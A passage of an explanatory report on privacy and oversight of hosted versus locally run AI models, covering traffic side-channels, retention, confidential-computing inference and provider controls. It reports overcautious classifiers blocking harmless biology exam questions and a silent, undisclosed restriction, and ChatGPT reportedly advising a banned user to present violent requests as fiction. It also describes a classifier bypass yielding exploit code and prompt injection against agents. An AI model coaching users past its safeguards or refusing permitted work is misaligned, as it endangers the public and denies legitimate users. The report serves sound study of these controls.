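An internet provider, a government or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi can record the size and timing of each encrypted piece of a hosted model's reply. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether this is enough to reveal a conversation's topic. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times to the model they were testing, and mixed the results with those from 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained software to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the encrypted traffic alone. They did this for 28 hosted models. On a measure of how well it found the target conversations without false alarms, the software scored above 97% for 17 of them.

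Sensitive conversations are much rarer in real traffic. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, an observer could still find 5 to 20% of the targets for those models without any false alarms. That projection is shaky, as they partly acknowledge. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the share of correct flags falls from 100% when the observer looks for a fifth of the targets to 10.5% when they look for half. A single false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated test conversations would explain the drop:

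0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 10,000 ÷ 2,340) ≈ 10.5%

The 100% figures may therefore mean only that no false alarm happened to occur in a few thousand conversations. A test that small cannot rule out that real traffic would produce many false alarms for every correct flag.

OpenAI and Microsoft have since made the attack harder by adding filler of random length to each piece. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the software's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the attack is probably no longer practical at that level with current methods.

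Traffic can reveal more than a topic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unauthorised AI use in companies, describes an earlier attack that reconstructed 27% of responses from the lengths of their tokens. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues identified with 97.7% accuracy which of ten models had produced an answer, and with 76.7% accuracy which of six kinds of request the user had made. A real observer would have a harder task, because the researchers used only 60 different prompts and gave their software every possible category in advance.

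### How long providers keep conversations

A provider's retention terms determine how much a court, an intruder or a buyer can obtain. The table shows the consumer terms of three large providers. The OpenAI entries come from the company's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

| Provider | Saved chats | After the user deletes a chat | Training on chats |
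|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Google | 18 months by default | Up to three years if a person has reviewed the chat | Yes, if the "Keep Activity" setting is on |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them | Up to 30 days | Only if the user allows it |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can all keep data longer than usual for legal or security reasons. Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking its rules. If the user allows training on their chats, it keeps them for up to five years without the user's identity. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days.

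Terms can also change after people have signed up. Anthropic (2025) gave existing consumer users until 8 October 2025 to accept new terms and decide whether to allow training on their chats. The change applied only to new chats and old ones that users resumed.

Business customers generally get stronger protection. OpenAI does not train on their content by default. It keeps API logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, unless it has approved the customer for zero retention. Google has separate terms for work and school accounts.

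For the most capable models, however, zero retention has become harder to get. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. The rule applies even when customers use the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic offers some customers a temporary exemption while it introduces a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. OpenAI is previewing its own way to combine zero retention with safety monitoring, according to *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026).

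### One prompt on a local machine

Suppose someone uses a laptop with a model already installed to summarise a long letter from a hospital. They paste the letter into a chat application, which passes it to the inference software on the same laptop. The software runs the model on the laptop's chip and keeps the KV cache in the laptop's memory. The application displays the summary and saves the conversation in its history. None of these steps needs a network connection.

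| Who might see the conversation | Hosted model | Model on the user's laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's systems and staff | Yes, under the provider's terms | No |
| Later training runs | Depends on the terms and settings | No |
| A court | Can order the provider or the user to hand it over | Can order only the user |
| An intruder | Can attack the provider or the laptop | Can attack only the laptop |
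| A buyer of the provider | Yes, if chats are part of the sale | No |
| A network observer | Can see the size and timing of messages | Sees no trace of the conversation |

The last row changes if the model runs on a different machine, such as an office server. The answer then travels over the office network, where its size and timing could reveal the same patterns. Pouryousef and colleagues tested models that they ran on their own server. Ollama's server does not encrypt its traffic unless the owner adds other software to do so. Without that software, anyone able to intercept the traffic could read the letter itself.

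### What can still expose a local conversation

Malware on the laptop can usually read any file that the user can. LM Studio, for example, saves conversations as ordinary files in the user's own folder. AI Engineer's *Local and On-Device AI* points out that running the model in an isolated process does not help if the attacker controls the operating system. Malware can also record the screen, which exposes hosted chats as easily as local ones.

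If a local application saves its chats, a search of the device could reveal the whole history. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to search a phone, even after arresting its owner, but border officers claim broader powers. Disk encryption helps if the laptop is switched off and the owner doesn't unlock it. A hosted temporary chat may be safer than a local application that saves everything for someone who worries more about a partner or a border officer looking through their laptop than about a court order to a provider. Turning off the local history would also reduce that risk.

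Backups can copy conversation history off the device. Android's automatic backup includes most application files by default, so a conversation processed locally may still end up on a company's servers. Whether the company can read it depends on who holds the encryption key.

Applications may also send telemetry, which is data about how people use the software and what goes wrong. A crash report might include part of a prompt unless the developer took care to exclude it. Downloading a model reveals to the download site's operator which model the user chose, but it does not upload any conversations.

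By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. If the owner changes that setting without adding a login, strangers may be able to use the model. Xu and colleagues found thousands of installations where this was possible.

Agents expose more data because they often need the internet. If a local agent searches the web for the diagnosis in the hospital letter, the search company receives the diagnosis. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agents' network traffic, shows that fetching a web page also creates DNS lookups, the requests that turn a site's name into an address. An observer can often see which site the agent visited, even when encryption hides the page. A malicious page can also hide instructions that trick the agent into sending private files to an attacker. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the agent much less useful.

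People who need a hosted model can still do part of the work locally. *Where should the AI actually run?* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) describes a small model that runs in the user's browser and replaces names, addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the text leaves the device. The filter can miss details, and the remaining text may still identify someone, for example if a letter mentions a rare illness in a small town.

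### Windows Recall

Local AI can create a sensitive record that did not exist before. Microsoft's Recall, for example, saves a screenshot of the user's Windows computer every few seconds and uses AI on the computer to make the text and images searchable, so that people can find something they remember seeing. Microsoft says the screenshots stay on the device.

Soon after Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont found that a test version kept the text from its screenshots in an unencrypted database. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a program that could copy and search the database. Ordinary spyware has to run on a computer for months to record months of its owner's activity, but with this version of Recall it could have collected the same information at once.

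Microsoft postponed the release of Recall, then made it optional, encrypted its database and required users to confirm their identity before opening it. The revised version came out in April 2025. These changes make the database much harder to steal, but someone who knows the owner's PIN may still be able to browse it.

Recall can also capture messages from people who never chose to use it, if they send them to someone who did. In May 2025, the messaging service Signal began blocking screenshots by default in its Windows app. Without the block, Recall could have kept messages long after they were set to disappear.

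### Confidentiality, privacy and data protection law

Confidentiality means protecting information from people not authorised to see it. AI Engineer uses "privacy" to mean handling information about people appropriately. An employer could use a model on its own server to search staff messages for signs that someone plans to resign. The messages would stay confidential because no outsider would see them, but the employees could reasonably feel the employer had invaded their privacy.

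The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies according to who uses personal data and why, not whether the data leave a device. It exempts people who use data for purely personal or household activities, so someone who summarises a relative's letter at home has no duties under the regulation. The exemption is narrow, and in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street. It also would not cover a doctor who summarises patients' letters on a home laptop, because that is work.

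An organisation that runs a model on its own hardware still needs a legal basis for using personal data. It must use no more than it needs, keep the data secure and delete them when it no longer needs them. People can also ask for a copy of the data about them, which may include saved prompts and answers. But the organisation doesn't need a data-processing contract with an AI provider, and if the data stay in the EU, it doesn't have to meet the rules on sending them abroad.

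If an application never sends personal data back to its developer, the developer is usually not responsible under the GDPR for what users do with the application. If it sends back crash reports containing parts of prompts, the developer generally becomes responsible for handling those reports lawfully. Separate EU rules on electronic privacy generally require a company to get consent before storing or reading information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has requested. These rules can apply even when the information is not personal data.

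## Private inference in datacenters

Private inference is an attempt to keep the efficiency of a datacenter while stopping the provider from reading its users' conversations. Apple, Google and Meta each run such a service on hardware that limits what their own staff can see.

### Protected machines and signed reports

On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read the memory of the programs running on it, including users' prompts and the KV cache. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor designed to prevent this. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the rest of the server never receives, and detects attempts to alter the data or code inside. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX. Nvidia's recent datacenter chips have a matching mode, so a processor and a graphics chip can work together as one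 protected unit.

A user also needs a way to know that the protection is switched on. Attestation provides this with a report, signed by the hardware, of which software a remote machine is running. When the machine starts, the processor calculates a digest of the software it loads, which is a short string that changes if even one character of the software changes. The processor then signs the digest with a secret key tied to that chip. A phone can check the signature using the manufacturer's public key, and the server's operator can't forge it.

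Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An operator could write a program that copies every prompt to a file and still get a valid report for it. Outsiders therefore need a way to find out what the approved software does.

### One request, step by step

Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes the whole process. Suppose a WhatsApp user asks for a summary of their unread messages.

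1. The app gets an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. It then contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address. Meta's systems pick a server without knowing who is asking.
2. The server creates a new pair of encryption keys inside the TEE, one public and one private. The processor signs a report that covers the server's software, the public key and a random number that the phone has just sent.
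3. The phone checks the report. The signature must trace back to AMD, and the random number must match, which rules out an old report copied from another session. The report must also match the server's public key, or an attacker could attach a genuine report to a different key. Finally, the software must appear in a public log kept by Cloudflare, another outside company. If any check fails, the phone sends nothing.
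4. The phone encrypts the messages with a key that only it and the TEE hold. Meta's network carries the encrypted text but can't read it.
5. Software inside the TEE decrypts the messages and passes them to the model, which may run in a second TEE after the same kind of check. The model writes the summary in protected memory, and the software encrypts it and sends it back.
6. The software discards the messages and the KV cache when the request ends. It has no database and writes nothing from the request to storage. If the user asks a follow-up question, the phone has to send the earlier conversation again.

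Web searches are an exception. If a response requires current information, the model writes a search query that leaves the TEE as plain text and passes through Meta's systems to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, limits each query to 100 characters and allows up to five per prompt. Users can see the queries or turn searching off. The queries still reveal to the search engine what somebody asked about, as a local agent's searches do.

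### What the user still has to trust

The user no longer has to trust everyone with access to the server, but they do have to trust the companies that designed its chips. Meta says defeating its attestation would require collusion with its hardware suppliers, which it doesn't try to defend against. The user also relies on Meta's app to do the checks. A malicious update could make the app skip them, although outside researchers might notice.

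Mistakes in firmware and software are a more ordinary risk. Google Cloud's *Release notes* record a flaw in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026 and another affecting AMD's SEV-SNP in April. Google had dealt with the AMD flaw by the time it published the notice, but was still working on the Intel one. Each of Meta's protected machines serves several users, so one software flaw could expose many people's messages.

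Researchers with physical access to servers have broken protections of this kind, including on recent processors. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to withstand such attacks. Meta acknowledges the risk and relies partly on guarding its buildings. It also tries to make it impractical to target a particular person by assigning users to servers without knowing the users' identities.

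That last defence makes targeting harder but doesn't remove the risk. Suppose an insider had tampered with one server out of 1,000, and that each session went to a random server. A single session would have a 0.1% chance of reaching the bad one. Over 700 sessions, the chance of reaching it at least once would be about 50%:

1 − 0.999^700 ≈ 0.50

The insider would not have the person's name, but the messages might contain it.

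A protected machine can still leave some data unencrypted. The Nvidia H100 graphics chips that Meta uses do not encrypt their own memory or the fast links between chips. Meta argues that both are very hard to tap because they are so fast and because the memory sits inside the chip's package. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200, can encrypt the links.

### How the three services differ

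Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, before the other two services. Apple's original design document, *Private Cloud Compute*, bars the servers from keeping personal data after they send the answer, "including via logging or for debugging". According to the design notes quoted by Gruber (2024), Apple also left out remote logins and interactive debugging tools so that its own engineers can't use them to get around the rule.

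Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The TPUs don't have a standard TEE, but Google says its hardened TPU system has comparable properties. Google pairs the TPUs with AMD processors that have a standard TEE.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
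| Hardware | Apple chips; Intel processors and Nvidia chips in Google's datacenters | AMD processors and Google TPUs | AMD processors and Nvidia H100 chips |
| Public inspection | Apple commits to publishing all server programs and giving researchers access to live test machines | Google publishes digests of the programs and has had an outside audit | Eligible researchers can examine the programs, but not the models or system prompts |
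| Logging | No personal data kept in logs | User data blocked from leaving by default; Google sees anonymous statistics | Only approved messages and numerical measurements leave the TEE |
| Uses | Siri and other Apple Intelligence features | Suggestions on Pixel phones and summaries of recordings | Message summaries, writing help and private chats in WhatsApp |

Google's Private AI Compute gave outsiders the least to inspect when it launched in November 2025. A published digest lets researchers see that a program has changed, but not what it does. The phone checks the first server it contacts, and Google's internal systems check the servers behind it against Google's own reference values. Google planned to let experts inspect more of the evidence later. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* lists the first uses as Magic Cue, which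 makes suggestions on the Pixel 10, and summaries in the Recorder app.

Meta lets researchers examine more, but keeps its system prompts private. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The public log contains digests of these prompts, so outsiders can tell when Meta changes one but can't read it. This secrecy matters most for web searches, because a system prompt could encourage the model to put more of a conversation into its queries, though the user could still see those queries.

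Meta also has to keep user data out of its logs. While a protected machine starts up, it can export any log message, because it doesn't yet hold user data. Once it has created its encryption keys, a filter blocks every message that doesn't match an approved pattern. The filter is part of the software that the phone checks, so Meta can't loosen it without being noticed. Operators can still see figures such as memory use and chip temperature.

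#### Google models in Siri

The new version of Siri uses models that Apple built with the technology behind Google's Gemini. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) lists five new models and three levels of privacy protection. A request can run on the device, on Apple's servers or, for the most demanding tasks, in Google's datacenters.

Apple keeps control of the software in all three places. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company's devices send data only to servers running software that Apple has approved, even when Google owns the machines. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. For parts that could leak user data, hardware from at least two independent suppliers must attest to the software. Google and Apple have also made the software that manages the host machines open to inspection,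 according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

This arrangement usefully splits trust between two companies. Google owns the building and the servers, and Apple approves the software, so neither controls both. Meta controls both in its own system. But Apple writes the software at each end of the connection, so its customers still have to trust Apple or the researchers who check its work.

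In an interview reported in *Federighi und Co. über die enge Google-Kooperation*, Apple executives said that the new Siri doesn't use the Gemini app, Google Assistant or the systems that run models for Google's own customers. Christoffel (2026) reported in July, in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, that Apple nevertheless asks for permission before certain features send data to Google's datacenters. When Apple announced the expansion in June, it said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

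### What the protection costs

Private inference can keep most of a datacenter's efficiency because several users can share a protected machine, which still processes their conversations in a batch. Meta, for example, runs its models with a version of vLLM, as many ordinary hosted services do.

The most detailed measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on reduced output by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software, but often by 30 to 40% with standard software.

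Most of the avoidable loss comes from the way the processor gives instructions to the graphics chip. Each instruction has to cross an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test with a model of 9 billion parameters, each decode step needed about 185 instructions, adding 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. The share of output lost is:

loss = added time ÷ (normal step time + added time)

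That comes to 34% for the batch of eight in this test. A larger batch makes each step longer but adds hardly any instructions, so the loss shrinks. The B200 in the earlier worked example took 19 milliseconds per step with 64 users, and the same delay would cause a loss of about 11%. Software can also record a whole step as a single instruction, which cut the added time from 141% to 4% in a simplified test.

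A large model spread over several chips also loses performance because the chips encrypt the data they exchange. For MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1.5% on four B200s. On eight, the loss was around 3% with 32 simultaneous conversations and 5.4% with 64 or 128. Small differences between these figures mean little, since the loss for the same eight-chip setting ranged from 1% to 4.8% across tests. The loss was larger for short answers, at about 14% when the model wrote only 256 tokens.

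Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures. But studies of older chips found a similar pattern. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured losses of under 10% on an H100, which shrank with larger batches and longer prompts. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on the H200, with large losses for small batches.

Asad and Grunseid also write that the protection doesn't affect energy use. Their results support this for well-configured software but not for standard software. In the worst case, the chip's power draw fell from 687 W to 543 W, but its output fell from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805, so energy per token rose by 29%. That would reduce the datacenter's 13-fold advantage over the Mac Studio in the earlier example only to about tenfold. A 5% loss of output would leave it at roughly 12-fold.

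These tests leave out the computation needed to reprocess earlier messages. An ordinary service can keep the KV cache between a user's questions, but Meta's deletes it after each answer and has to process the whole conversation again for the next one. If each of ten exchanges adds 500 tokens, the server processes 27,500 tokens in total instead of 5,000. Because prefill takes relatively little compute, this matters mainly in long conversations.

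### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server's hardware with the prompt. The phone encrypts the prompt, and the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers without ever decrypting them. Only the phone can decrypt the answer. This works because calculations on the encrypted numbers carry over to the originals:

decrypt(encrypt(a) × encrypt(b)) = a × b

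The method is still far too slow for a chatbot. The server has to represent the encrypted numbers as very large polynomials, so each multiplication takes much more arithmetic than usual. Each multiplication also adds a little random error, and the server must regularly run a slow procedure to keep the error from corrupting the result.

In a 2025 paper, researchers led by Jungho Moon ran BERT-base, an older language model with about 110 million parameters, on 128 encrypted tokens. It took about ten minutes on one datacenter graphics chip. The same chip would take a few milliseconds to process unencrypted text, so encryption made the task roughly 100,000 times slower. A method 100 times faster would still take about six seconds. Modern chatbots have many times more parameters and must repeat the calculation for every token they generate.

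### What the provider can no longer see

A provider that can't read prompts loses much of the oversight it would lose if people ran the model at home. Its staff can't review suspicious chats or search old ones for signs of misuse. It also has no stored conversations to give to a court or sell in a bankruptcy. But it still runs the service, so it can restrict access, change the model and place filters inside the protected machine.

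Google limits use without linking prompts to people. One server checks the user's device and gives it an anonymous token, and a separate server accepts the token and runs the model. The first server can cap the number of tokens it gives each device, but it never receives the prompts. Meta's credentials work similarly, and each can be used only a limited number of times. Neither company could ban someone for a prompt it can't see, though either could presumably refuse credentials to an account it had banned for other reasons.

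A provider can also replace a model that turns out to give dangerous answers. Meta gives each software version an expiry date, months away for models and weeks away for the operating system. It can withdraw a version early by adding it to a list that it publishes every three hours. Phones won't connect to a server running a withdrawn version, whereas a copy of a model on someone's own computer keeps working.

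Filters inside the TEE can read the conversation even though the company can't. Meta says some of its models classify the text they receive, and its public log includes entries for the thresholds used in "integrity checks". The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the instructions for an "Output Guard" model when it audited the message-summary feature. Meta designed the system so that its staff can't learn the classifiers' results. It also hides how much data is sent, because the amount could reveal the result.

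A filter can therefore block an answer without alerting anyone. In May 2026, Meta launched Incognito Chat, which lets WhatsApp users talk privately with its chatbot. Will Cathcart, who runs WhatsApp, said the chatbot would steer people away from harmful topics, then refuse to answer and eventually "just stop interacting with the user completely", according to KSL's *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*. But if the server keeps no history, the user may be able to start a new chat and try again.

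Google has given fewer details. Its announcement, *Private AI Compute*, describes the new protection as "in addition to our existing AI safeguards", but doesn't explain how those safeguards work when Google can't see the text. Google collects anonymous statistics from some services, which could in principle show how often a filter blocks requests, but not whose requests. Apple's announcement about Google's datacenters doesn't mention misuse filters.

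Providers could build a filter that reports serious cases to their staff. Attestation would let outsiders discover the filter, so users could at least know about it before typing anything. But the filter would break the promise that nobody else can read the conversation, and any false alarm would expose an innocent person's chat.

The lack of records can also make it harder to hold a provider responsible for bad advice. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, thinks people's questions to an AI should stay private but sees a risk that nobody will be accountable for its answers, according to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*. WhatsApp users can keep a report of their private requests and the answers on their own phone, but the setting is off by default.

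Misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests is the hardest to catch this way, because a filter that checks one conversation and keeps no record of it can't detect the pattern. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule is meant to reveal this kind of misuse.

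## Which controls a provider has and which survive local use

The provider of a hosted model can use nine controls, from checking the user's account to withdrawing the model. Nearly all of them depend on the provider's servers or staff, so they don't carry over when someone downloads the weights. A company that rents out chips keeps a few of them, and the maker of a vendor-installed model can still update it. None of the nine controls applies when someone runs downloaded weights offline.

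### Accounts and usage limits

A user opens an account by supplying an email address, a payment card or sometimes an identity document. The provider links each request to the account and decides which models the account can use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of controls on AI models in use, reports that Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data in certain circumstances. It also reports that OpenAI's API has a free tier and five paid tiers, which customers reach by spending between $5 and $1,000.

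A customer's spending doesn't reveal what they intend to do, so providers vet customers separately before giving them access to the riskiest abilities. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, which has some safeguards removed, went only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure.

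Location checks are easy to evade. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a group of users got around OpenAI's restrictions with VPNs, services that make internet traffic appear to come from somewhere else.

Usage limits cap the requests and tokens that each account can send. Once an account exceeds its limit, the server returns an error and the user has to wait. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, while its highest allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens. These limits can slow down misuse that needs volume, such as mass-producing spam, although even the lowest tier allows 72,000 requests a day and a determined user can open more accounts. They don't stop someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

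### Filters, rerouting and the launch of Claude Fable 5

An automatic filter checks the prompt, the answer or both. It usually relies on a classifier, a smaller AI model trained to recognise prohibited content. If the classifier flags the text, the system blocks the answer or takes some other action. A more cautious classifier misses fewer harmful requests (false negatives) but stops more harmless ones (false positives).

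Providers differ in how much control they leave to their customers. Ansari found that Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, while Google lets its customers adjust the thresholds for four kinds of harm. OpenAI offers developers a free moderation service, but it only covers applications whose developers use it. Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers.

Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model into a competitor. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user saw a notice. Anthropic could make the classifiers very cautious because a user whose harmless request was flagged still got an answer, though a weaker one. Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

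The rate was much higher than that average in some subjects. In an informal test posted online, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) confirms that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the rerouting of biology-related questions to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists get little use from Fable 5 unless Anthropic approves them for special access.

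False negatives are harder to measure, because a provider may never learn about a harmful request that its filter missed. Testers can look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, one outside partner sent Fable 5 single-message requests for help with cyberattacks and got no harmful answers, even when it used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test.

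Within three days of the launch, the US government had learned of a narrower bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

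A 99% success rate leaves room for persistence. If each attempt had a separate 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The real risk is probably lower, since repeated attempts with similar wording tend to fail for the same reason. Anthropic also says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Still, a filter works much better if the provider notices the first 99 attempts and closes the account.

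A filter is also of limited use if people can get the same help elsewhere. When Anthropic tested weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's line of open-weight models. Anthropic reasonably argues from this that the bypass was minor, but the result also means that blocking the technique on Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers.

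When a safeguard limits answers without notice, users can't tell that this is why an answer is poor, so they can't report false positives. Fable 5 originally limited its help with developing advanced language models without telling users when it did so. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised and made the restriction visible, according to Fortune (2026).

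### Patterns across conversations

A provider can detect some misuse only by comparing many conversations. Its software and analysts search stored chats, earlier flags and account details for connections, such as one task divided among several accounts. This requires records, so it doesn't work where protected hardware hides the conversations from the provider. It can also miss a slow campaign if the records expire first. Ansari lists a 90-day monitoring period for most models on Google's cloud and 60 days for some of the most capable.

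OpenAI's bans of Russian and Iranian accounts in October 2026 show what this kind of analysis can uncover. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives apparently ran through an invented identity. They recruited local researchers, who seem not to have known about the Russian connection, and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. The Iranian network invented seven Western journalists and used them to spread nearly 100 articles, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

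The Russian operators exposed themselves to OpenAI by using ChatGPT for office work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they mostly used it to write progress reports for their superiors, so OpenAI could read what they claimed to have achieved and check it. OpenAI found that false stories placed in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts.

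A small local model could have written those progress reports, and OpenAI would then have seen much less of the campaign. The bans also had limited effect, because much of the research centre's published material came from its human researchers and OpenAI had no power to close the centre.

One provider usually sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian group that returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. Sharing information can help companies see more of an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, says Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Providers can't see how a model is used offline,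 so they have no information about that use to share.

### Human review, bans and the police

Human reviewers read the conversations that automatic systems flag and decide whether the user has broken the rules. They can recognise a novelist or a security researcher whom a classifier might misjudge. But they can also be wrong, and when an offence is rare, many of the conversations flagged for it are false alarms.

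Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would flag 99 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flags would be correct:

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.01

After the review, the provider can warn the user, suspend the account or contact the police. A suspension fails if the user opens another account or moves to another service. The provider may also fail to report a real threat to the police, or may report an innocent person.

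#### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before dying by suicide. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company's automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. The reviewers had banned the user but found no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI then required before contacting the police. About a dozen employees had debated whether to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

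The ban didn't keep the shooter off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered the shooter's second account only after the shooter's name became public. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises an investigation by Mark Follman of Mother Jones magazine, who reviewed large parts of the chat history. On the second account, ChatGPT reportedly explained why OpenAI's system had flagged the earlier conversations and suggested presenting violent requests as fictional or hypothetical. It sometimes refused to discuss violence, but the shooter got answers by rewording the requests. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged this account.

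The automatic detection therefore worked the first time, but the later controls failed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. O'Leary writes that the company would report the first account under its current rules, which no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack for a report to be made. According to the letter, work on the new criteria began "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. OpenAI could then have checked old cases against the new standard, but the letter doesn't mention such a check.

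David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the police. The legal scholar Michael Geist opposes making police reports the main remedy and argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) for greater openness about how companies handle such cases. A broad duty to report could expose many innocent people to police attention. If a service with 500 million users wrongly reported one in 100,000 of them, the police would receive 5,000 false reports.

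That is a good argument against reporting everything a classifier flags. It is weaker in this case, because trained staff had already read the conversations, found them serious enough for a ban and discussed calling the police. Based on the reported facts, OpenAI should have alerted the police. The published evidence doesn't show whether they could have prevented the shooting.

Families of seven victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI in April 2026, and people who were at the school filed another 30 complaints in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). In October, OpenAI asked a court to review the British Columbia privacy commissioner's demand for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler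 Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the company also lost a bid to keep the shooter's chat logs secret.

If the shooter had used an offline model, OpenAI would have had no conversations to flag.

### Correcting or withdrawing a model

A provider that learns of a dangerous fault can change the filters, retrain the model or switch it off. Because users reach the model through the provider's servers, the change can apply to everyone at once. The provider may still fix the wrong problem, act too late or cut off many legitimate users.

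Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching them. After learning of the Amazon bypass, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. The controls required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July with the new classifier.

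The episode shows how completely a provider can withdraw a hosted model, and how blunt that control becomes when identity checks are weak.

### What survives in each arrangement

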